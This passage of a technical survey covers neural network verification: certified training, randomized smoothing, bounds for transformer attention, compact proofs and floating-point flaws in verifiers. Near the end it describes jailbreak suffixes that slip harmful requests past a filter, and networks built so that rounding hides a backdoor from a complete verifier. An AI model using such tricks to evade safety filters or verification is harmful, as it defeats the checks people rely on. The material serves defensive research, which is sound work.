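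A typical closed-loop tool starts with a set of possible states, bounds the controller's outputs for that set, and uses a model of the machine to compute a set that contains every possible next state. It then repeats these steps. Errors can build up quickly if the tool does not track how the output depends on the state. Suppose the state $x$ lies between −1 and 1, the controller outputs $u = -0.5x$, and the next state is $x + u$. The true range halves at every step. Interval arithmetic treats $x$ and $u$ as independent, so it puts the next state between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps, the computed range is about ±58, while the true range is within ±0.001.

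Zonotopes and star sets avoid this error because they describe $x$ and $u$ with the same unknowns. CORA and NNV, two VNN-COMP entrants that also handle closed loops, use them for this purpose. NNV can propagate star sets through both the network and the model of the machine. In exact mode, it describes all inputs that lead to a violation.

An SDP can keep the same connection through the matrix entry for the product $xu$, and both DeepSDP and Chordal-DeepSDP have handled small control problems. But a tool that follows the system step by step may have to solve a new SDP at each step for each piece of the starting set, while a zonotope method needs only one pass through the network each time.

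## What guarantees can large networks get through training or random sampling?

How hard a network is to verify depends heavily on its training, so builders can train networks to be easier to verify. Certified training includes a bound that is quick to compute in the loss, so that the network learns weights for which the bound is tight. Randomized smoothing replaces the network's answer with a majority vote over its answers on many noisy copies of the input. The guarantee comes from the statistics of the vote, so the method needs no bounds on the network.

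### Interval bound propagation

Most certified training relies on interval bound propagation (IBP), the interval arithmetic that supplied the neuron ranges for the first SDPs. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe it as pushing a box through the network. If the box has center $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, a layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ turns them into

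$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU then acts on the two ends of each range, $\mu' - r'$ and $\mu' + r'$, and the result is the box for the next layer.

The earlier network has a lead of $1.75 + 2a_1 - a_2$, where $a_1 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$, $a_2 = \max(0, 2x_1 + x_2)$ and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The intervals going into the neurons have half-widths 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 1 = 3. After the ReLUs, $a_1$ lies between 0 and 2 and $a_2$ between 0 and 3, so the lead is at least 1.75 + 0 − 3 = −1.25, while its true minimum is 0.75.

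Certified training feeds this bound into the usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, which for a single rival class is $\log(1 + e^{-\text{lead}})$. In the example, the loss is 0.16 at the center of the box and 0.39 at the worst input, while the IBP bound on the worst-case loss is 1.50. Training can lower that bound by raising the lead or by shrinking the box. The upper limit of $a_2$ is the sum of the absolute weights, 2 + 1, so cutting the first weight from 2 to 1 would raise the bound on the lead by 1. This training makes the network easy to verify, but it also holds down weights that the classifier may need, which lowers accuracy.

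IBP takes about as much computation as running the network twice. Training needs a bound for every image at every step, so an SDP that takes minutes per image is too slow.

### Why the loosest bound often trains best

Networks trained with linear relaxations have usually done worse than networks trained with IBP, even though linear relaxations give tighter bounds. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes this to the smoothness and continuity of the loosest bounds.

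CROWN's standard rule for choosing slopes can make its bound jump after a tiny change in the network, which never happens with the IBP bound. In the example, the rule gave the first neuron a slope of 1, for a bound of −2.25. If the neuron's bias falls even slightly, the rule switches to a slope of 0 and the bound jumps to about −1.25. Gradient descent works poorly with such jumps because it relies on small changes in the weights having small effects.

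*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) mentions a second reason, which is that training with IBP makes the network's interval bounds much tighter, unlike training with other relaxations. The looseness measured on an ordinary network is therefore weak evidence of how loose IBP will be on a network trained with it. The preference for IBP may not last, since De Palma cites evidence that tighter relaxations allow more expressive networks, as well as research on smoothing their losses.

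### Mixing bounds with attacks

Training on the IBP loss alone restricts the weights more than necessary. Newer methods combine it with the loss on inputs found by an attack. MTL-IBP, for example, minimizes

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

The attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and IBP gives an upper bound. SABR, another such method, runs IBP only on a small box around the attacked input. Neither the MTL-IBP loss nor the SABR loss is guaranteed to be an upper bound, but the final guarantee is still sound because a sound verifier checks the trained network. Verification does take more computation, however. On one CIFAR-10 network trained with MTL-IBP, fast bounds verified 51% of the images and branch and bound verified 63%.

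The best weight for IBP can be very small. Melis and colleagues tried values of this weight, α, from 0.0005 to 0.05 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. Lowering α raised ordinary accuracy throughout, and raised verified accuracy until the networks became too hard to verify.

Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same design. In CC-Dist, De Palma trains the new network to reproduce the teacher's last hidden layer. In AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues train the new network to give the same class probabilities on attacked images as the teacher gives on clean ones. The table lists some of the best results under ℓ∞ changes, next to those of adversarially trained networks of the same design. AutoAttack is a set of attacks that is stronger than PGD alone.

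| Data and radius | Method | Accuracy | Verified accuracy | Adversarial training: accuracy | Adversarial training: survives AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | AD-CERT | 98.9% | 94.0% | 99.4% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% | 88.7% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 35.8% | 73.6% | 42.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 39.8% | 30.7% | 46.8% | 33.2% |
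| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.6% | 14.1% | 40.3% | 25.3% |

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by about 10 percentage points at the small radius and 20 at the large one. The loss is larger when measured against ordinary classifiers, which can exceed 95%.

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate and resist attacks better, but verifiers can prove almost nothing about their robustness. De Palma ran a branch-and-bound verifier on the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images, with a perturbation radius of 2/255 and a limit of 600 seconds per image. It certified 1.2% of the images for the adversarially trained teacher and 64.4% for the network trained with CC-Dist.

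### How much of the progress is real?

Kaulen and colleagues tuned four methods with the same automated search and found that earlier comparisons had often reflected how well each method was tuned. The Tiny-ImageNet result in the table comes from their search and uses a method from 2024, yet it still beats AD-CERT's 28.2%. Melis and colleagues' experiments support this finding. When they trained CC-Dist in their own setup, it verified 59.8% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, almost 5 points fewer than De Palma had reported.

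At a radius of 8/255, progress has nearly stopped. Well-tuned plain IBP verifies 35.4%, half a percentage point less than AD-CERT. SortNet, a network designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, reaches 40.4%. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limit at this radius.

Many published figures are also somewhat too high, because researchers commonly choose their settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose them on a fifth of the training images instead, nearly all results on CIFAR-10 got worse. (Setting those images aside may have left less data for training, which could explain part of the drop.)

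### Randomized smoothing

Let $f$ be any classifier. Its smoothed version $g$ adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, asks $f$ for a class, and returns the class that $f$ would choose most often over all possible noise. If that class has probability $p > \tfrac12$, then $g$ gives the same answer for every input within an ℓ2 distance of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so a standard normal variable is below $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ with probability $p$. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) credits the result to Cohen and colleagues (2019).

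The formula can be understood from the case of a flat boundary. If $f$ switches class at a plane a distance $d$ away, the noisy input stays on the near side with probability $\Phi(d/\sigma)$. Substituting this probability for $p$ in the formula gives $R = d$. For a given $p$, no other boundary shape allows a smaller perturbation to change the vote, so the radius is safe for any classifier. The proof does not depend on the internal structure of $f$, so $f$ can have any size and architecture.

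Suppose σ is 0.5 and $p$ is 0.9. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28, the certified radius is 0.64. But nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so it has to be estimated by sampling. If 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies get the same class, then $p$ is at least 0.890 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified radius drops to 0.61.

The guarantee therefore has a small chance of being wrong, here at most one in a thousand for each image. Hu and colleagues consider this unacceptable where security is critical. In this example, the same 10,000 samples still give a radius of 0.60 with an error chance of one in a million, contrary to their objection that higher confidence requires many more samples.

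Sampling limits large radii more severely. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same class, the 99.9% lower bound on $p$ is 0.9993, so the radius cannot exceed 3.2σ. Using 100,000 copies raises this limit only to 3.8σ. Large radii therefore need strong noise, which hides detail and lowers accuracy. Sun and colleagues address this by letting a second smoothed network choose σ for each image. The certificate then holds only within the radius where that choice stays constant, and the permitted chance of error is split between the two networks. The second network adds about 60% to the computation but improves results at both small and large radii.

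### Diffusion models as denoisers

An ordinary classifier does badly on very noisy images. Training it on noisy images can help, as can removing the noise first. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) removed the noise with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by predicting the noise in a picture. They combined a public diffusion model of 552 million parameters with a public classifier of 305 million and retrained neither. The pair counts as one classifier $f$, so the theorem applies unchanged. On ImageNet, the combined model certified 71% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method.

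Diffusion models normally remove noise in hundreds of small steps. Carlini and colleagues used a single step, which was faster and gave the classifier better images. They suspect that repeated steps destroy information, because each one adds a little new noise and the model has to generate the missing detail.

Whatever noise the denoiser misjudges stays in the image, and the classifier has never seen such leftovers. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, search for noise that produces especially misleading leftovers and train the classifier on the results. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, instead train one network to classify noisy images directly, using ideas from diffusion models. Certified accuracy on ImageNet compares as follows:

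| Method | Test images | Samples per image | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 1,000 | 10,000 | 71% | 54% | 38% | 30% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 100 | 10,000 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |
| Lei and colleagues, largest network | 500 | 100,000 | 64% | 51% | 40% | 33% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images, so their figures have standard errors of 4 to 5 points. Their lead at radius 0.5 could be due to chance, but their lead at 1.5 is too large for that. Each row also reports the best result across several noise levels at each radius, so no single classifier achieves the whole row. Hedayatnia and colleagues' classifier for radii up to 1.5 is 79% accurate on unaltered images, and their classifier for larger radii is 68% accurate.

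These figures are far higher than those for networks with a built-in Lipschitz constant, which verified 22% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1, but the Lipschitz guarantees have no chance of error. As with Lipschitz certificates, an ℓ2 radius becomes very small when converted to ℓ∞, so a radius of 0.5 covers changes of only a third of a brightness step. Other kinds of noise give guarantees for ℓ1 changes, where the limit is on the total size of all changes.

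Lei and colleagues needed about 4 minutes to certify one ImageNet image with 10,000 samples using Carlini and colleagues' method, and 6 seconds using a smaller version of their own network. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with an analytic estimate of how noise passes through the network, which makes certification nearly ten times as fast as standard smoothing.

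### Verify any network, or build a verifiable one?

An SDP certificate covers the network as it is, with no chance of error beyond rounding, and it can handle ℓ∞ changes and other quadratic specifications. Certified training also gives a deterministic proof, but for a different, less accurate network. Smoothing's guarantee applies only to the vote, so whoever deploys the system has to use the vote and run the network many times for every decision.

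Dathathri and colleagues argue for verifying "verification-agnostic" networks, which are not specially trained for verification. Methods that can do this let builders use whatever training gives the most robust network, and they suit production systems whose training is hard to change. A specification can also contain a network of its own. For example, a generative model might describe how a face looks under different lighting or with a different skin tone, and the verifier then has to handle that model even if the classifier is easy to verify.

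Results on MNIST suggest that builders who want a guarantee can choose a network that allows one. At a radius of 0.3, Dathathri and colleagues' SDP verified 43% of images for an adversarially trained network. Even a perfect verifier could not have exceeded 80% for that network, while certified training reaches 94%.

On CIFAR-10 the reply is weaker. Melis and colleagues' teacher has 88.7% accuracy, and 72.4% of images survive AutoAttack at 2/255. If those images are truly safe, a good enough verifier could certify 7 points more than certified training does, on a network almost 10 points more accurate. No current verifier comes close. The SDP's best result at this radius was 48%, on a smaller network, which is still far more than the 1.2% that branch and bound certified on De Palma's teacher.

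The argument about production systems has been weaker since 2020, because Carlini and colleagues showed that smoothing can work without retraining. The systems that are hardest to retrain also tend to be the largest, and full SDPs scale only to around 20,000 neurons. For an image classifier with hundreds of millions of parameters, smoothing is the only one of these methods that gives any guarantee without retraining. It does not help with specifications that contain a generative model, because its theorem covers only distances between inputs. For those, someone also has to verify the generative model or train it to be verifiable.

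## Can any verifier handle transformers and language models?

Verifiers can prove properties of small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, but not yet of language models as large as the ones people use. One of the larger text models in recent experiments has six layers of width 512 and classifies reviews as positive or negative. A semidefinite relaxation from November 2026 works on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, but covers only one attention head at a time.

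### What attention adds

A transformer stores a vector for every token and updates it in each layer. First, attention heads pass information between tokens. Then a feedforward network with one hidden layer processes each token separately. In an attention head, every token $j$ has a query $q_j$, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$, which are linear functions of its vector. For token $i$, the head computes

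$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j,$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The score $s_{ij}$ measures how relevant token $j$ is to token $i$. The softmax, the second formula, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the average of the values with these weights. In GPT models, a token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens.

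In a ReLU network, the weights are fixed, so the only nonlinear steps are the activation functions. In attention, both factors in the products $q_i \cdot k_j$ and $a_{ij} v_j$ depend on the input. Transformers also normalize each token's vector by subtracting the average of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. Skip connections add the input of each step to its output.

### Which of these steps are quadratic?

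Products suit a semidefinite relaxation, because the matrix $P$ already has an entry for every product of two values. Normalization fits too. Let $c$ be the vector after subtracting the average, $d$ its number of entries and σ an extra variable for the standard deviation. The normalized vector $z$ then satisfies

$$\sigma^2 = \tfrac1d \|c\|^2 + \epsilon, \qquad \sigma \ge 0, \qquad \sigma z = c,$$

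where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Skip connections are linear, although they link layers that would otherwise be separate in the sparsity pattern.

The exponential in the softmax is not quadratic and needs a further approximation. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) bounds it from both sides. If $t$ is the logarithm of an attention weight $a$, then $a = e^t$. The condition $a \ge e^t$ is convex, so a solver can impose it exactly with an exponential cone, a constraint that interior-point methods can handle alongside PSD constraints. The condition $a \le e^t$ is not convex, so Ataei replaces the curve with the straight line between its endpoints, like the upper edge of the triangle relaxation. When $t$ lies between −1 and 0, the true weight at $t = -0.5$ is 0.607, and the line allows values up to 0.684. Halving the interval around the same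 point cuts the error to about a quarter, from 0.077 to 0.019. GELU, the smooth activation function in GPT-2's feedforward steps, needs its own approximation.

### How large would the matrix be?

Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens and a layer has 14,336 hidden units per token, a plausible width for a model with several billion parameters. The layer then has about 14 million neurons. A dense matrix over them has 2 × 10¹⁴ entries and takes 1.6 petabytes in double precision. This figure assumes that every neuron can vary and that the solver stores the whole matrix without exploiting sparsity.

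The matrix would shrink to 16 terabytes if 90% of the neurons were stable ReLUs and the verifier could remove them all. But GELU is curved everywhere except at isolated points, so a GELU neuron is never exactly linear over a range of inputs.

Allowing only one token to change shrinks the matrix if that token comes late in the text. If it is the last of the 1,000, only its own 14,336 neurons vary, and their matrix takes 1.6 gigabytes. If it is the first, attention spreads the change to all the other tokens before the first feedforward step, and the matrix still takes the full 1.6 petabytes. In models such as BERT, where tokens also attend to later ones, the changed token's position doesn't affect the matrix's size.

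Chordal sparsity helps somewhat, because the feedforward step never multiplies hidden units of different tokens. But attention multiplies each token's query by the keys of all earlier tokens. This fills in much of the rest of the sparsity pattern, and at least one block has to cover the vectors of all tokens together. With 4,096 entries per vector, this block would have 4.1 million rows and take 134 terabytes to store.

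### A semidefinite bound for one attention head

A single head is much smaller, because it uses each token only through its query, key and value. In GPT-2 small, these have 64 entries each, so a token contributes 192 numbers plus its attention weight. Ataei's relaxation puts all of them into one PSD matrix and bounds how far the head's output can move in a chosen direction.

Ataei shows that the softmax is not what makes this problem hard. Let $h_j$ be the value of token $j$ along the chosen direction, and suppose that the query token stays fixed. The output is a ratio of two sums, so it can reach a level λ exactly when some allowed input satisfies

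$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j - \lambda) \ge 0.$$

Each term depends on only one token, so the terms can be maximized separately. On GPT-2's heads, finding the exact worst case this way took a median of 0.13 seconds. The same idea works for lists of allowed word substitutions, even if the query token changes. With 20 words and 10 candidates for each, there are 10²⁰ possible texts, but it is enough to try each of the 10 candidates for the query and maximize over the other words separately. This works for a single head that reads the words directly. In later layers, each token already depends on several words, so the terms can no longer be maximized separately.

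If the query and the keys vary together, the score contains a product of two unknowns. Ataei proves that the problem is then NP-hard for two tokens that each vary within a box. When the score between the two tokens can vary by 1.12 to 2, no efficient algorithm can always keep its error within 1/200 of the output's range, unless P = NP.

The relaxation is provably accurate for small perturbations, because its error shrinks with the square of the radius while the output's range shrinks only in proportion to the radius. Ataei tested it on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small with five short prompts, letting every token vary within a ball. The table shows the median amount by which each bound exceeded the worst case found, as a percentage of the output's actual range, for a head that reads five tokens.

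| Radius, relative to the token's length | CROWN | α-CROWN | Ataei's certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| 0.2% | 18.6% | 15.9% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | 64% | 53% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% |

Ataei's certificate was tighter in every case. CROWN took at most 0.02 seconds and α-CROWN at most 0.7, while the SDP took 22. The perturbations are tiny, but GPT-2's attention is sensitive to them. At a radius of 1%, the computed upper bound on the most uncertain attention weight is typically 14 times the lower bound.

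The median time rose with text length, to 115 seconds for nine tokens and 382 for thirteen, roughly in proportion to the cube of the matrix size. If this trend continued, verifying a head on 1,000 tokens would take more than five years, and one copy of its matrix would fill 298 gigabytes. Memory use also depended on the formulation. Modeling software that first rewrote the problem as its dual turned every matrix entry into a separate equation and used up 186 gigabytes on a nine-token example. The direct formulation stayed below 18 gigabytes even for thirteen tokens.

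Ataei also describes a sparser version with one block of at most 386 rows per key. Its size grows linearly with the length of the text and it has the same error guarantee, but nobody has yet measured how much accuracy it loses in practice.

### From one head to a whole block

The perturbations in these tests start after normalization, so the relaxation did not have to handle that step. Verifiers that bound one operation at a time do particularly badly on normalization. Suppose a vector with 768 entries, the width of GPT-2 small, starts at zero and moves a distance of at most ρ. Its variance can then reach at most ρ²/768. A verifier that bounds each squared entry separately has to allow almost the full ρ² for every entry, even though the entries cannot all be that large at once, so its bound on the variance is 767 times too large.

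Ataei measured the same effect on complete GPT-2 blocks, which consist of attention, normalization and a feedforward step. The theory predicts that bounding operations separately overestimates the nonlinear part of a block's response by a median factor of 140. At small radii, CROWN's overestimates were 1.3 to 2.3 times the predicted ones. A relaxation that couples all the operations in a block could avoid much of this error, but Ataei leaves that to future work.

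### Bound propagation through whole transformers

Despite this looseness, bound propagation can handle whole transformers if they are small. A method from 2020 by Shi and colleagues replaces every product in attention with linear bounds. For $q$ and $k$ between −1 and 1, it uses the upper bound

$$qk \le q - k + 1.$$

This bound is exact at (−1, 1) but gives 3 at (1, −1), where the product is −1. The mirror-image bound, $k - q + 1$, is exact at (1, −1) and gives 3 at (−1, 1). *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) combines the two. The smaller of two numbers $A$ and $B$ equals $A - \max(0, A - B)$, so a ReLU can express the tighter bound at every point. The verifier can tune that ReLU's slope α, as α-CROWN does. In the example, α = ½ gives the bound $qk \le 1$.

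They tested this on classifiers with one to six layers, width 512 and eight attention heads, and on TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. The task was to decide whether a movie or Yelp review is positive. The input set was an ℓ1 ball around one word's vector, and the verifier searched for the largest radius it could certify. On six-layer networks, tuning the slopes let the verifier certify radii up to 3.6 times as large as the 2020 method did. The average time per task for movie reviews rose from 11 seconds to 16 minutes on two A6000 GPUs. On TinyBERT, it rose from 4 seconds to almost 5 minutes, and the radii were up to 2.7 times as large.

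The six-layer networks have 3,072 hidden feedforward units per token, about one fifteen-hundredth as many as GPT-3. Their normalization also omits division by the standard deviation, which is one of the difficult steps. A ball around a word's vector may contain few or no other words. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using regions that enclose meaningful alternatives.

Verifiers can also bound the softmax more tightly. Suppose an attention head reads three tokens with values 3, 1 and 0, and each score can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Bounding each softmax weight separately allows each to be as high as 0.79, which gives an upper bound of 3.15 on the output, even though a weighted average of these values cannot exceed 3. In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) prove that the output is largest when the tokens with the highest values have their highest possible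 scores and all the others have their lowest. A verifier therefore only has to sort the values and try each cutoff. In the example, the best cutoff raises only the first score and gives 2.47, the tightest bound possible from the score ranges alone. On small attention models for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the method usually matched or beat α-CROWN and branch and bound while using a fraction of the computation.

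Other verifiers, including DeepT (Bonaert et al., 2021) and PyRAT, handle transformers with zonotopes. α,β-CROWN includes GenBaB, which extends branch and bound to general nonlinear functions. Splitting a ReLU at zero leaves two linear pieces, but splitting a product or an exponential leaves two smaller curved pieces, so the bounds improve with each split but don't become exact after a fixed number of splits. α,β-CROWN still settled more than half of the 2026 competition's problems on small vision transformers.

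Chiu and colleagues say bound propagation can scale to networks with millions of neurons. Language models add a further difficulty because the verifier needs a range for every attention score, and a 1,000-token text has about 500,000 scores per head and layer.

### Shorter proofs from knowing how a network works

All these verifiers use only a network's architecture and weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten proofs by first working out what algorithm a network has learned. They also proved a lower bound on accuracy over all possible inputs, rather than robustness around one input.

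Their transformers have one layer, one attention head and no feedforward step. Each reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to return the largest. The researchers trained 151 of them, which averaged 99.92% accuracy. They found that the head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to.

Trying all 16.8 million possible inputs proves the network's exact accuracy. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention computes an average. If the network is right on certain simpler sequences containing only the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it must also be right on the original sequence. Even shorter proofs assume that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to, and allow for the worst possible error in everything this assumption leaves out.

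| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention depends on size | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder handling of sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The first simplification saves a factor of 4 million and loses less than 5 percentage points, while the next saves only another factor of 16 and loses 25 points. The last two rows differ in how they minimize a sum such as $f(x,y) + g(y,z)$. Minimizing the two terms separately lets $y$ take a different value in each. If the average of $g$ over $z$ is first moved into the first term, this mismatch affects only a small remainder.

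Small unexplained errors are the main obstacle. One path through the network bypasses the attention head and contributes almost nothing to the answers, but a crude bound on its leftover error reduced the proved accuracy from 63% to 0.0003%. Gross and colleagues expect such errors to compound in larger networks, because a proof has to cover the case where they all add up in the worst way, unless someone can explain why they don't.

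*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a work on the philosophy of interpretability, treats compact proofs as a test of how well researchers understand a network, since a better explanation should allow a tighter bound or a shorter proof. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), later work by Wu and colleagues on networks that learn group operations found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for the same proof length.

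Writing a new proof by hand for every network does not scale, so *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines how to automate it. A crosscoder is a second network that describes the activations in all layers with one shared set of features. The proof follows the crosscoder's error from layer to layer:

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\, \varepsilon_{l-1} + \text{(new error in layer } l\text{)},$$

where $K_l$ is the layer's Lipschitz constant. If every constant were 2, an error in the first layer would grow a thousandfold over ten more layers. For TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the bound on the whole model is too loose to prove anything. Within one feedforward layer, it does carry information. Much of the new error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps raised the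 strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, while the crosscoder's reconstruction error grew by 20%.

### What sampling can guarantee

Sampling avoids the size problem because it only requires running the model. If none of 3,000 prompts drawn at random from some distribution leads to a forbidden answer, the failure rate on that distribution is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, whatever the model's size. But an attacker does not draw prompts at random, and prompts that always produce a forbidden answer can exist even when the failure rate is very low. The verifier NNV includes a similar sampling method based on conformal prediction, which uses test runs to estimate a range for future outputs. Kaulen and colleagues note that this method scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

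Randomized smoothing can protect against deliberate changes to a text if the noise is suited to words. Suppose a language model classifies many copies of a text, each with every word hidden independently with probability 0.9, and the majority decides. If an attacker replaces one word, that word is hidden in 90% of the copies, so no class can gain or lose more than 10 percentage points of the vote. With two classes, a true vote share above 60% is therefore safe. For five replaced words, the threshold rises to 91%, because all five are hidden in only 59% of the copies. As with images, a small chance of error remains. The model also has to judge a 20-word review from about two visible words, and the guarantee applies only to classification into fixed classes, not to text generation.

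*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) protects a chatbot with a separate filter for harmful prompts. Attackers often append a string of tokens to make a harmful request pass. The method deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a limit, and runs the filter on each version. If the attacker added no more tokens than the limit, one version is the original request. The system rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version, so it catches the attack whenever the filter would flag the original request. This guarantee needs no bounds on either network, but it depends on the filter recognizing the original request, and checking many versions makes the filter more likely to reject a harmless prompt.

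## How far can a certificate be trusted, and what does it leave out?

Nearly all the proofs described so far treat a network as a function of exact real numbers. A computer rounds the result of almost every operation, both when it runs the network and when it runs the verifier. A certificate can therefore be false because the deployed network computes something slightly different from the function in the proof, or because rounding in the verifier made an invalid proof appear valid. Even a correct certificate covers only its specification, which is usually limited to a small ball around one input.

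### False certificates from rounding

A double-precision number has 53 significant bits, so it cannot represent odd integers above 2^53. The sum (2^53 + 1) + 1 comes out as 2^53, while (1 + 1) + 2^53 gives the correct 2^53 + 2. The result depends on the order of addition, which varies between processors and software libraries.

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) builds a small network around this effect. Its key neuron can reach the value ω − ω + 1, where the weight ω is at least 2^54. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1. MIPVerify, the exact verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, passes the problem to a general-purpose solver, which can add the numbers in another order, lose the 1 and get 0. MIPVerify then reported that every input belongs to one class, although some belong to the other. It made this mistake in all 8,500 settings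 tested, with each of three solvers. Spreading the large weight over 20 or 50 layers made the trick harder to spot, but it still worked almost every time. A network of this kind can also hide a backdoor inside a larger one. In an MNIST example, a top-left pixel brighter than 0.05 triggers the backdoor, and the verifier does not detect it.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for inputs that MIPVerify had wrongly certified, without changing the network's weights. They darkened a test image until the verifier only just certified it, then used the verifier to find the input in the ball with the smallest margin. They changed this input at random by about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel, trying to make rounding error change the network's predicted class. Across 64 images and five common ways of computing a convolution, they succeeded in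 82 of 320 cases. A fast GPU algorithm, which had the largest rounding errors of the five, accounted for 32 of the 82.

Looser verifiers were safer in this test. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, because its bound is too loose to prove a barely positive margin. Jia and Rinard could still get a false certificate from CROWN by choosing the network's weights themselves. They also warn against ad hoc repairs, such as verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because the rounding error may exceed the difference.

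The danger seems small for ordinary networks. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, attacked a Lipschitz certifier that computes in exact fractions and whose code has been proved correct. On three normally trained networks, he found false certificates only at radii of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ or less, and none for ordinary test images at the usual radii.

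Murray then tampered with the MNIST network by adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect at the output. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and they do not change the Lipschitz constant. But in single precision, numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so rounding erases much of the network's signal. The network was still 98.3% accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found an image within that radius that the network classifies differently. On a CIFAR-10 network treated the same way, he found 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of the total. A buyer checking a network from an untrusted supplier therefore has more reason to worry about rounding than a developer checking their own.

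### Allowing for rounding

Murray's remedy is to bound how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the ball, and to certify an image only if the lead is large enough to cover this error as well. The check still takes milliseconds per image. It loses few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network at higher precision recovers most of them.

Other verifiers round lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers, in their description for Kaulen and colleagues, say that it is sound for floating-point computation. But outward rounding alone can fail to account for a different order of addition. A verifier that computes (1 + 1) + 2^53 gets exactly 2^53 + 2 without rounding, so its range excludes the 2^53 that the deployed network may produce by adding in another order. Slides from Continental (2026), a car parts supplier, describe a verifier that covers different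 orders, but its publication is still to come.

Another option is to change the network so that all weights and activations are multiples of fixed step sizes. If the steps are large compared with the rounding error, the computer can remove the error completely by rounding each result to the nearest allowed value, so every implementation gives the same answer. Jia and Rinard recommend such quantized networks, though they note that researchers have studied their training and verification much less.

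### Bugs in the verifiers

Verifiers also contain ordinary programming mistakes. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer, but only if someone notices the error. To help expose such errors, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, for which they trained 26 small networks to misclassify inputs chosen in advance and to resist attacks everywhere else. Strong attacks failed to find 206 of these planted counterexamples. Any verifier that "proves" one of those 206 problems must have a bug, because a counterexample is known to exist.

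α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both did so on two networks with average pooling, a step that replaces each small window of values by its mean. Both programs use the same library for their bounds, and the library assumed that neighboring windows never overlap. Agreement between the two was therefore no independent confirmation. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs, on a network with tanh activations and on two vision transformers, for reasons that remain unknown. In that year's competition it had reported proofs for every problem in a vision transformer benchmark, and these turned out to be unsound too. That is a further reason for caution about ACT's perfect result on vision transformers in 2026.

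### Turning an approximate SDP solution into a proof

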